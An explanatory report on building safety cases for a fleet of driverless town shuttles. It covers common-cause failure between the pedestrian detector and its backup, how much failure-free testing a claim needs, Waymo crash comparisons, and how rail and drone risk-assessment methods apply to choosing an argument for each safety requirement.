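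| Event | Probability at this step | Frequency per hour | Frequency per year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounter | | 0.2 | 12,000 |
| The detector misses the person | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 |
| The backup also fails | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0012 |
| The collision causes a serious injury | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00024 |

The estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ serious injuries per hour is 25 times lower than the target and means one injury in more than 4,000 years. Other hazards, such as brake failure, would add to it, but the target seems to leave plenty of room for them.

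### When one cause defeats both safeguards

The calculation assumes that the backup works at least as well for pedestrians the detector missed as for any others, which may be false. A wet black coat that is hard for the camera to see at dusk may also reflect too little laser light for the lidar to detect. Or the detector may miss someone on the kerb who then steps onto the path too close to the shuttle for the backup to stop it in time.

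These are common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats two or more safeguards. Engineers often estimate them with a beta factor, written β. Here it is the share of detector misses that also defeat the backup:

P(both fail) = p × [β + (1 − β) × q]

The detector's miss rate is p, and q is the backup's failure rate for the remaining misses. If β is 5%, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴ × [0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³], or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The injury rate is then:

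0.2 × 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is about 50 times the earlier result and twice the target. The fleet would cause one serious injury about every 82 years instead of the permitted one every 167 years.

Official guidance warns against assuming independence. For redundant rail systems, Jovicic requires a common-cause analysis and an estimate that includes shared components, such as power supplies and inputs. Ciuffo and colleagues describe dividing a risk criterion among several weaknesses if harm results only when all of them occur together and the design makes them independent to a certain degree. Using both a camera and a lidar helps make their weaknesses independent, but the difference between the sensors doesn't show how often both fail to detect the same pedestrian.

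Average failure rates can hide the tendency of two safeguards to fail together. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen in rain, and both safeguards fail 11 times as often in rain as in dry weather. The detector's miss rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ in rain and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in dry weather, which averages 10⁻⁴. The backup's failure rate is 5.5 × 10⁻³ in rain and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in dry weather, which averages 10⁻³. Even if the failures are independent within each kind of weather, both safeguards fail together at more than three times the rate found by multiplying the averages. The injury rate rises from 4 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

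*Bounding the Black Box* divides its limit among operating conditions and weights each condition by how often the vehicle meets it. The operator could use the same method to show the effect of rain. But the operator would have to weight the joint failures of the detector and the backup, because averaging their failures separately would hide the effect again.

### Why the dependence is the number to argue about

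With a β of 5%, most of the obvious improvements do little to reduce the injury rate:

| Change | Serious injuries per hour |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The backup's other failures become ten times rarer | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The detector misses half as many people, and β stays at 5% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The detector misses half as many people, but still misses all those who defeat the backup | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
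| β falls to 1% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

A more reliable backup would barely reduce the injury rate, because nearly all the remaining injuries come from situations the backup can't handle even when it works. Halving the detector's misses brings the rate close to the target, but only if the detector also improves on the pedestrians the backup can't handle. Retraining may mostly fix the easier cases, which would improve the detector's overall score a great deal but leave the injury rate almost the same.

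Critics can fairly call the 5% value for β invented, but assuming independence sets β to zero, which also needs evidence. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that gives redundant sensors a β between 1% and 10%. The shuttles would easily meet the target at 1% but miss it by a factor of four at 10%. The method was designed for hardware faults, however, so it may not fit a learned detector paired with a lidar monitor.

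The Office of Rail and Road expects a risk estimate to be accurate enough that minor changes in its assumptions don't lead to significantly different requirements. The shuttle estimate fails this test because raising β from 2% to 3% increases the injury rate from 8.4 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target, to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds it. The operator can't use the result to support R3 until it has better evidence about the value of β.

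A safety case can start from a risk target and calculate the probability of a collision per dangerous encounter that the target permits. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this by dividing the average time between encounters by the minimum acceptable time between collisions. In the paper's shuttle example, there is one dangerous encounter every five hours. Since one collision in five causes a serious injury, the target allows one collision every two million hours. Dividing five by two million gives a permitted probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per encounter.

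The detector misses one person in 10,000. If these missed pedestrians are allowed to use up the whole budget for serious injuries, the backup may fail in at most 2.5% of those cases. The budget table's limit of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for faster collisions lowers this to 2%. Testing the backup with randomly chosen pedestrians won't show whether it meets this limit, because the detector would have found nearly all of them. The operator has to collect encounters that the detector misses and test whether the backup stops the shuttle in at least 98% of them. If it doesn't, the operator must change the design or the way the shuttles drive, for example by lowering their speed.

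## Checking the numbers against tests and service data

The operator has to show that the backup stops the shuttle for at least 98% of the pedestrians the detector misses. Suppose engineers stage such encounters on a track and the backup passes every time. If its true failure rate were 2%, the probability of passing n independent tests in a row would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at 149 tests. After 149 passes, engineers then say they have shown a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence.

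### The rule of three

For any failure probability p, the number of failure-free tests n must satisfy:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the engineers need about 3/p failure-free tests.

The same rule works for failures per hour or per kilometre. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, take their baseline for road testing from an example in ISO 21448:

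required driving = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the chance that a system at that rate passes anyway. The standard doesn't prescribe a value for α. The numerator is 4.6 at 99% confidence, 3 at 95% and 1 at 63%. A company could therefore cut its test driving by two-thirds by lowering its confidence level from 95% to 63%, at a higher risk of approving an unsafe system.

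A confidence of 95% means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass such a test at most one time in 20, not that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

For the shuttles, which have about 12,000 dangerous encounters a year, the rule gives:

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ serious pedestrian injuries per hour | 30 million hours | 500 years |
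| The detector and backup both fail in fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters | 600,000 encounters | 50 years |
| The detector misses the person in fewer than 10⁻⁴ of encounters | 30,000 encounters | 2.5 years |

Even the 50 years wouldn't be enough for R3, the limit on pedestrian injuries. The target allows both safeguards to fail in at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, and showing that they meet it would take 1.2 million encounters, or 100 years.

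The 2.5 years for the detector are manageable only if the operator can count its misses. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps back from the shuttle, its own log won't record the miss. The operator therefore needs a separate record, such as roadside camera footage that people review. The encounters must also be independent and typical of the service. If the same schoolchildren cross in front of the same shuttle every morning, 1,000 of those crossings provide much less evidence than 1,000 crossings by different people in different weather.

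### After a failure or a software update

If the detector misses one person after 20,000 encounters, it has failed the test, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that the operator can't extend the test to make up for the miss. The operator could have planned from the start to allow one miss, but the test would then need about 4.7/p encounters instead of 3/p, which would take four years instead of two and a half. Switching to the longer test only after a miss gives the detector a second chance, so a detector exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

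A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses one person in every 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, would fail nearly four times in five. To have a good chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate about a tenth of the permitted rate.

Some statistical methods let engineers check results continuously and stop early. Betschinske and colleagues found that the best known of these, Wald's sequential test, rarely reduces the minimum amount of driving. At 99% confidence, it does so only if engineers accept a more than roughly 92% chance of rejecting a system that is as good as they hoped. Its main advantage is that engineers don't have to start again after a failure.

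A software update is a more serious problem, because the earlier encounters tested only the old detector. If the manufacturer retrains the detector every six months, each version has only about 6,000 dangerous encounters. Even if a version misses nobody, the operator can claim only that its miss rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the assumed rate.

The manufacturer can recover some of the old evidence by storing the sensor data and running the new detector on it, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. This works for software changes if the engineers have validated the replay, but not if the manufacturer fits a new camera or moves the old one, because the recordings no longer match what the camera would record. A replay also can't show how a pedestrian would have reacted if the new software had braked earlier.

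### Testing the parts separately

Misses are more frequent than collisions, and collisions are more frequent than serious injuries, so the operator can collect evidence on misses and collisions faster than on serious injuries. ISO 21448 allows engineers to split a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones and test each link. If a chain has two links with uncertainties α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the combined result is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂).

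To show the required joint failure rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, the operator could test each safeguard at 97.5% confidence. The detector would have to go about 37,000 encounters without a miss, which would take just over three years. The backup would have to stop in about 150 tests where the detector has missed someone. These two sets of tests would replace 100 years of driving.

The 150 missed pedestrians are hard to find. A detector that passes its test hasn't missed anyone, so the operator has to get them elsewhere. It could use people that an earlier version of the detector missed, or dummies in wet black coats at dusk. It would then have to show that these cases resemble the ones the current detector would miss in the town. Betschinske and colleagues regard as unsolved the similar problem of whether data from an earlier system still give a valid estimate for a new one.

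Near misses are another source of frequent data. Engineers can record how close each shuttle comes to a pedestrian and use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Researchers who tried this on ordinary driving data obtained collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, and needed much less driving than counting collisions would. But the results depended heavily on how they measured closeness. Most of the shuttles' near misses would also involve people the shuttle had detected and braked for, so the data might reveal little about the risk to people it fails to detect.

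### Using earlier evidence

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to account for what they knew before the test. They describe their initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results. With a neutral prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible, the required driving is still about 3/A. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the requirement to about 1.9/A. The operator would then need 19 million hours instead of 30 million, although it had learned nothing new about the shuttles. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the neutral prior until engineers agree on how to base a better prior on earlier experience.

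Real experience can be much more valuable than a favourable prior. If the manufacturer had 2,000 identical shuttles in other towns, they would drive six million hours a year and could supply the 30 million hours in five years. The operator would have to show that those shuttles used the same software at similar speeds on similar streets. Experience with an earlier model is weaker evidence, since even a small software change can alter how a vehicle behaves.

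### Sampling the dangerous scenarios

Most hours on the road are uneventful, so engineers can save time by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes how to turn the test results into an estimate of risk. For each scenario, engineers multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the expected harm, then add up the products.

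Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van in one dangerous encounter out of 1,000. The shuttle team simulates 10,000 encounters and includes this event in half of them, 500 times its natural share. To correct for this, the team counts each collision in those runs as 1/500 of a collision. If the shuttle hits the child in five of the 5,000 runs, the estimated collision rate is 10⁻⁶ per encounter, below the permitted 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

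This method is called importance sampling, and it works well if the team has guessed correctly which encounters are dangerous. Ordinary encounters make up only half of the runs but nearly all real encounters, so each collision in them counts about double, and a single one would raise the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Even 5,000 ordinary runs without a collision can only rule out rates above 6 × 10⁻⁴. The team would need over a million ordinary runs, which is possible in a simulator but useful only if the simulator is accurate.

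Choosing the scenarios is also difficult. Databases can help, but Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for how many are enough. Engineers usually assume that a vehicle that handles two similar situations will handle the situations between them, but research has shown that this isn't always true.

### A two-part assessment from October 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an outside body could run without knowing how a vehicle works inside. The first, like a driving test, checks separate skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and includes more hard cases than easy ones. The second puts the vehicle into simulated town traffic, where other drivers make dangerous moves far more often than in reality. Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate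 for this.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of 14 skills. It hit nobody in 50 cases with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but collided in 79% of the 33 cases where someone crossed elsewhere. In about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, it had an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan (3.00 × 10⁻⁶). The laps also exposed a fault that stranded the car in a small roundabout when another car entered at a particular angle and distance. The developers then fixed the fault.

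A thousandfold difference is large enough that considerable errors in the simulator would not erase it. Comparing people with a system that crashed about as often as they do would require a much more accurate simulator. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence of accuracy: their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, very close to the real rate. However, their method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes match real statistics, so some of the agreement comes from this adjustment.

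The biggest gap for the shuttle operator is that the simulated car didn't have to detect anything, because the team gave it the true positions of all other road users. If the operator did the same, the result would leave out missed pedestrians, which are the main concern in R3.

The pass marks in the first test also need care, because the stated confidence depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. On a real track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases tried. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten passes can only rule out failure rates above 26%. The team presented these trials as a demonstration that the method works on real vehicles.

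### Checking a simulator

A safety case that uses simulation results also needs evidence that the simulator is valid. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* calls for documented validation of the scenario database, the sampling method, the track equipment, and the models of sensors, vehicles and people.

For the shuttles, the engineers could use the simulator to predict the results of 200 track tests before running them. The tests would include low sun, dummies in wet coats and dummies half-hidden by vans. If the simulator predicts three misses and the detector misses 12 dummies, the engineers can't use the simulator to estimate the miss rate, even if it predicts the average stopping distance to within a few centimetres. If the predictions matched the track results, there would still be some doubt about the simulator's accuracy in rarer conditions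 that nobody had staged.

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, scenario tests, separate tests of components and Bayesian methods. The ratings are their own judgement, but they give detailed reasons for each. They concluded that several are promising but none can fully replace road testing.

### What robotaxis have shown

The largest body of driverless service data comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. It covers about 50 million of those miles, driven from 2021 to 2024.

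| Source and type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 3 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% lower |
| Waymo: injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93% lower | 85% to 97% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: all crashes worth reporting to police | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: nonfatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
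| Teoh and colleagues: pedestrian involved | 1 | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Teoh and colleagues: cyclist involved | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The intervals in the first two rows are approximate calculations from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact. The overall reduction is large in both sources, but the independent data are too sparse to establish whether there is also a reduction for pedestrians or cyclists.

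The human benchmark is harder to establish than Waymo's own crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where Waymo's cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police data for the whole urban area. To make Waymo's crashes comparable, they read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Both methods are defensible, and Waymo does better than human drivers under either.

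The human average also includes many old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also used a stricter benchmark of newer cars with driver assistance. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than the whole driving population, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Empty seats may explain more of the reduction in injuries, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside.

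Deaths are much rarer. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate, and about 215 million if there was one. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so another driver could cause that one. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test deaths separately, and it combines them with serious injuries.

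The results also apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies, which publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can include every company that reports to the US regulator, but a company could have a reassuring mix and still crash too often. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions, so a new version could be worse than the average without visibly changing it.

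The robotaxi data show that a driverless fleet can have a low rate of serious injuries on city streets, but not that the operator's shuttle does, because its sensors, software and remote assistance centre are different. The operator's target is also demanding. At 15 km/h, the 30 million hours it needs would amount to 450 million kilometres, slightly more than Waymo's entire driverless distance by June 2026, which was about 437 million kilometres.

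### When a number can't carry a claim

A numerical estimate cannot support a claim by itself if its upper confidence limit is above the target. After a first year without a serious pedestrian injury, the shuttle operator could rule out only rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is 500 times the target and would mean three serious injuries a year. The town could easily mistake the first year without a serious injury for proof that the shuttle meets the target.

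An estimate can also have a narrow interval and still be too weak, because the interval covers only chance variation in the data. It doesn't account for a simulator that left out the detector, recordings from a summer without rain, or software that the manufacturer has since retrained. It also leaves out doubt about untested assumptions, such as the share of misses that also defeat the backup.

Data too limited to confirm a claim can still refute it. If the shuttles exactly met the target, the chance of at least one serious pedestrian injury in the first year would be about 0.6%. One such injury that year would therefore be strong evidence that the rate was above the target, and the operator would have to revise the safety case long before the shuttles had driven enough to confirm the original estimate.

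## Choosing the argument for each requirement

The shuttle operator's hazard record still lists the argument for the missed pedestrian as "not yet chosen". European railway companies face the same choice for every hazard when they make a significant change, such as installing a new signalling system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives them three principles for showing that a risk is acceptable:

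- **Codes of practice:** the company applies written rules that control the hazard.
- **Reference system:** the company compares its system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in service.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** the company estimates how often the hazard causes harm and how severe the harm is, then judges the result against an acceptance criterion.

A company can use one or more principles for each hazard, and will probably use different ones for different hazards. The shuttle operator can use the same reasoning.

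### How the rail principles match the three arguments

Codes of practice correspond to both compliance and conformance arguments, because the rail method treats binding rules and voluntary standards alike as long as they pass the tests for relying on a code.

Explicit risk estimation is broader than quantitative hazard analysis because it also includes qualitative estimates. The Office of Rail and Road expects the choice between quantitative and qualitative estimates to depend on factors such as whether data exist and how much the company trusts them. A qualitative estimate that lists the causes of a hazard and the measures against each one is close to a design argument.

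Design arguments have no railway principle of their own. Whichever principle a railway company uses, the company identifies safety measures that become requirements for the finished system, then shows separately that the system meets them. A design argument for the shuttles, such as the one for the door interlock, has to both identify the safety measures and show that the shuttles meet the resulting requirements.

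Comparison with a reference system has no direct counterpart among the three arguments. The reference must be safe enough that the authorities would still approve it today, and it must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. Suppose the operator chose the doors of a driverless metro as the reference for R5, the requirement on door trapping. The metro is a better match than a bus because, like the shuttle, it has no driver to watch the doors. But metro passengers board from a level platform, whereas shuttle passengers step up from a kerb that may be icy or blocked by a bicycle. The operator could adopt the metro's requirements for the interlock, but would have to analyse the kerb separately.

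A good service record isn't enough, even when the new system closely matches the reference system. The Office of Rail and Road considers it unlikely that service history alone can prove a high-integrity technical system safe enough, because such systems must fail so rarely. The new system must therefore meet the same safety requirements as the reference, including its redundancy, engineering principles and development process. For the shuttles, such a comparison would be a design argument supported by service data. It would work well for doors but less well for a learned detector, because training two detectors on different images can make them behave differently even if they share the same structure and development process.

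### When a deviation requires an estimate

British guidance gives none of the three principles priority, and the EU regulation forbids the assessor to impose one. A company might therefore pick whichever principle is easiest to satisfy, but the regulation limits this by making the company show that it applied the principle adequately and used the principles consistently. The assessor can't demand an estimate in place of a code, but can conclude that the code doesn't control the hazard. A company that disagrees with part of the assessor's report must justify and document its disagreement.

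When neither a code nor a reference system covers a hazard, the operator no longer has a free choice, and the regulation requires explicit risk estimation. Deviating from a code doesn't automatically trigger this requirement. For the shuttle's door interlock, the operator would need an estimate only if it could neither show equal safety nor find another code or reference system that covers the difference. Even then, the bus-door code could cover the closing force.

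Once a suitable code or reference system has made a risk acceptable, the company doesn't have to estimate the risk as well. This saves a great deal of work, but a badly chosen code can then end the analysis of a hazard too early.

### The state of the rail rules in 2026

The EU regulation dates from 2013 and was last amended in 2015. On 24 June 2026 a committee of member states supported a mandate for the EU Agency for Railways to review the method it sets out and related methods, according to the Swedish transport agency (Transportstyrelsen) in *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026). The mandate calls for clearer definitions of significant and non-significant changes, and clearer procedures for companies that share or transfer risks. One member state feared that the phrase "harmonised process" could force every company into a single procedure.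 The Commission replied that it wanted to harmonise only the basic principles.

Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road's *Impact of ROGS*, a page on Britain's main rail safety regulations, reports that a 2025 review found that the British framework works well. The regulator is revising its guidance to explain how existing duties apply to digital technology, including AI, and plans to publish it by the end of 2026. RSSB, the British rail standards body, also expects the retained regulation itself to change. An April 2026 note on its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) schedules another review of that guidance for late 2026, after an updated regulation is released. Anyone who borrows the method should therefore record which version they used.

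### How drone operators get their objectives

Drone operators have less choice about the form of their argument. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a procedure for flights too risky for the simplest category of drone rules. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. It was still the latest version in the agency's June 2026 rule collection, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ESA publishes new revision of its Easy Access Rules for unmanned aircraft*. In January 2026 the Finnish authority, Traficom, was accepting applications under both 2.0 and 2.5, according to its *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026).

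The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then rates the risk of hitting another aircraft. Some precautions, such as flying when fewer people are around, can lower these ratings. The two ratings together set the flight's Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. The level determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives for the drone's design, the crew's training and the operating procedures.

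The amount of evidence also rises with the level. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes what the company that designed the drone must provide. Declarations are mostly enough up to level III. Level IV requires an EASA report verifying the design, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, as crewed aircraft normally do.

Individual safety measures have three levels of robustness. At low robustness, the operator must declare that it has met the objective and hold any required evidence, which the authority may ask to see later. At medium robustness, the declaration must refer to the evidence. At high robustness, the authority or a third party must check the evidence before the flights begin.

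SORA combines all three kinds of argument. Following it is an accepted way to comply with EU drone law, and operators meet its objectives through design and procedures. Its risk classes replace much of the numerical analysis, so a small company doesn't have to estimate failure rates it has no data on.

However, a class can be wrong for a particular place. EASA notes that census maps typically show commercial and industrial areas as unpopulated, although these areas may be crowded at certain times of day. An authority can assign such areas a high density, then let the operator count the people actually present and claim a larger reduction in risk. The shuttle operator would face the same problem in the market square, where few people live but hundreds shop on Saturdays.

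Roads have no equivalent of SORA, so the operator has no ready-made list of objectives for the shuttles. The operator can still follow SORA in requiring stronger evidence for more severe risks. The rail method is more useful for deciding which kind of argument the evidence should support.

### Seven questions about a requirement

The operator can ask the same seven questions about each requirement. The answers to the first two show how much a compliance argument can establish, the next two point to a design or quantitative argument, and the last three affect how much evidence and support the chosen argument needs.

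1. **Is there a binding rule?** If so, the operator has to show that it complies, whatever else it argues. A draft doesn't count. The British safety principles for automated vehicles were a draft when the consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, as noted in Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport and Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles closes consultation* (2026). A company that follows a draft can argue only from conformance.

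2. **Does the rule cover this hazard and this technology?** A rule may control the hazard in older machines but overlook the way an AI system could cause it. The European construction equipment association reports one example in CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026). EU experts are checking machinery standards for gaps, including gaps on AI-based safety functions. The EU will still cite a standard that has a gap, but with restrictions. A manufacturer that reads the standard without the restrictions could claim too much for it.

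3. **Can a measure remove the hazard, or can engineers test the measure directly?** If so, a design argument is usually the most convincing. A direct test reproduces the dangerous situation and is practical to repeat often enough. To show with 95% confidence that the door fails to detect a child's wrist less than once in 1,000 times, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 20 seconds per trial, a test rig could finish in 17 hours. The same approach would take the fleet 500 years for R3, the limit on pedestrian injuries.

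4. **Are failure data available?** A quantitative argument needs data from the same kind of equipment, used in similar conditions. Brake valves have such data, but a detector that the manufacturer retrained last week doesn't. Without data, a qualitative analysis is more honest than a calculation based on guesses.

5. **How severe is the harm?** A hazard that could kill someone needs stronger evidence than one that could bruise someone, and usually a supporting argument. Severity doesn't show which argument fits. A fatal hazard may have an excellent code, and a minor one may have none.

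6. **How novel is the system?** The rail regulation considers both what is new to the industry and what is new to the company. Codes and reference systems draw on past experience, so novelty weakens both. The shuttle's brakes are familiar to vehicle makers, but its remote assistance centre may be new to the industry and certainly is to a town bus company.

7. **What would the assessor accept?** The Office of Rail and Road recommends involving the assessor from the start of a project. The operator can then ask how small an object the door must detect before it builds the test rig. The assessor's agreement on a method doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict on the results.

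For R5, the EU vehicle rules of 2022 contain no duty about trapped passengers. A bus-door code covers the hazard but was written for buses with a driver. Engineers can test the door thousands of times, so they don't need to rely on general failure data for its sensors. A passenger who is dragged along could die, and the operator is new to doors without a driver. The assessor will probably want tests with ice, thin straps and small wrists. These answers favour a design argument, supported by conformance to the parts of the code that still apply.

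### The choices for the eight requirements

In the table below, the main argument provides most of the justification for claiming that a requirement is met. The supporting argument fills a specific gap in the main argument.

| Requirement | Main argument | Supporting argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Speed limit | Compliance | Design | The law sets a number that tests and logs can check. Reading temporary signs is a learned function and needs its own evidence. |
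| R2 Giving way at crossings | Design | Compliance | The law states the duty but assumes a driver who can see. Most of the evidence must show that the shuttle detects people. |
| R3 Pedestrian injury rate | Quantitative hazard analysis | Design | The requirement is itself a rate. The estimate depends on whether the backup works when the detector fails. |
| R4 Heavy rain | Design | Compliance | Engineers can test every step of the stop. EU law requires a safe stop but doesn't prescribe these steps. |
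| R5 Door trapping | Design | Conformance | Engineers can reproduce the hazard on a test rig. The bus-door code covers closing force and reopening. |
| R6 Brakes | Compliance | Design | The brakes are ordinary vehicle hardware, for which there are established rules. Tests with one part disabled cover the steepest slope on the route. |
| R7 Remote help | Design | Quantitative hazard analysis | Drills show whether staff and software respond correctly. Call data show whether there are enough staff. |
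| R8 Software updates | Design | Compliance | Engineers can test a lock that keeps unapproved software out of service. EU law requires the manufacturer to have sound update procedures. |

Five of the eight requirements depend mainly on design arguments, because the law often specifies what an automated vehicle must achieve but not how, and most of the shuttle's measures can be tested. R3 is the only requirement with a quantitative main argument, since no single test or rule can establish an injury rate.

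The main argument is hardest to choose for R2, where a lawyer might start with compliance because giving way at a crossing is a legal duty. The greatest doubt is about the detector, though, and if the operator made compliance the main argument, readers might expect evidence about the wording of the law instead. The legal analysis still has an important supporting role because it determines what "waiting" to cross means.

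Some choices also depend on the country. In Britain, R1 would need a quantitative supporting argument as well, because the legal test there is an acceptably low risk of infractions.

For R7, the supporting calculation shows how many assistants the centre needs. Suppose each shuttle calls for help once every four operating hours and each call lasts four minutes on average. With all 20 shuttles running, the centre receives five calls an hour. If calls arrive independently, the Erlang C formula, a standard method for staffing call centres, gives these results:

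| Assistants on duty | Calls waiting more than 30 seconds | Late answers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | about 580 |
| 3 | 0.36% | about 50 |

Even three assistants would miss the limit about once a week, so R7 is too strict as written. The operator could hire more staff or require an answer within 30 seconds for 99.5% of calls. It would still need a separate plan for storms, when calls don't arrive independently.

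Choosing a suitable argument doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Quantitative hazard analysis is the right method for R3, but the operator still doesn't know how often the backup also fails when the detector misses. The hazard record should therefore show that the operator has chosen the argument but not yet completed it.

### A brake standard for a learned detector

Suppose a draft safety case for the shuttles includes the claim that they stop for pedestrians because their emergency braking meets a brake standard. The claim sounds reasonable, since the standard is well established and every shuttle passed tests run by an independent laboratory.

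The mistake is that the brake tests begin with a command to brake and measure how quickly and steadily the vehicle then stops. If the detector misses a pedestrian, it doesn't send that command. Under the earlier assumptions, this would happen about 1.2 times a year, and even perfect brakes wouldn't help unless the backup acted.

A reviewer can find this kind of mistake by imagining the shuttle without the component in question. A shuttle with its cameras covered would still pass every brake test, so the tests provide no evidence about the detector. An emergency-braking test with a pedestrian dummy would be more relevant, because a shuttle with covered cameras would fail it unless the backup stopped the shuttle. But a few daylight crossings by a dummy wouldn't show how well the detector detects people in dark coats at dusk.

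The wording of a claim can also show that a standard covers only part of it. "Emergency braking" may mean the brakes alone or the whole chain from camera to brakes. If the standard uses the first meaning and the safety case uses the second, the evidence covers only the brakes. The hazard record should name the specific failure, in this case that the detector misses a person, so that the reviewer can look for a clause in the standard that deals with it.

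The mistake would be especially serious under the rail method, because if the team closed the hazard based on the brake standard, people might never ask about the detector again. The team should instead use the brake standard for R6 and support R2 with tests of the detector and the backup.

### An invented failure rate for a human error

The second mistake concerns the remote assistant who lets a shuttle pass a parked van without noticing a pedestrian. The team needs a probability for this error to include it in a fault tree. Someone suggests one wrong approval in 100,000, and with that figure the fault tree's result meets the target.

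A reviewer should first ask where the figure comes from. If the shuttles request such an approval once every ten operating hours, the centre handles 6,000 a year. By the rule of three, the team would need about 300,000 approvals without an error to support the figure. That would take 50 years, so the operator can't have observed the rate. A figure from another industry would need evidence that the work is similar, because an air traffic controller, for example, makes different mistakes from an assistant watching delayed video of a street.

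The reviewer should also change the number and see how the result changes. At one wrong approval in 100,000, the centre would make such a mistake about once in 17 years, but at one in 1,000 it would make six a year. If nobody can say which is closer to the truth, the calculation can't show that the risk is acceptable. A round number that puts the result just below the target is another warning sign.

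Rail design targets don't cover mistakes by staff, so the team can't solve the problem by borrowing one. Human error still belongs in the hazard analysis. The Office of Rail and Road lists it among the causes that a typical rail risk assessment should identify, but doesn't require a number for each cause.

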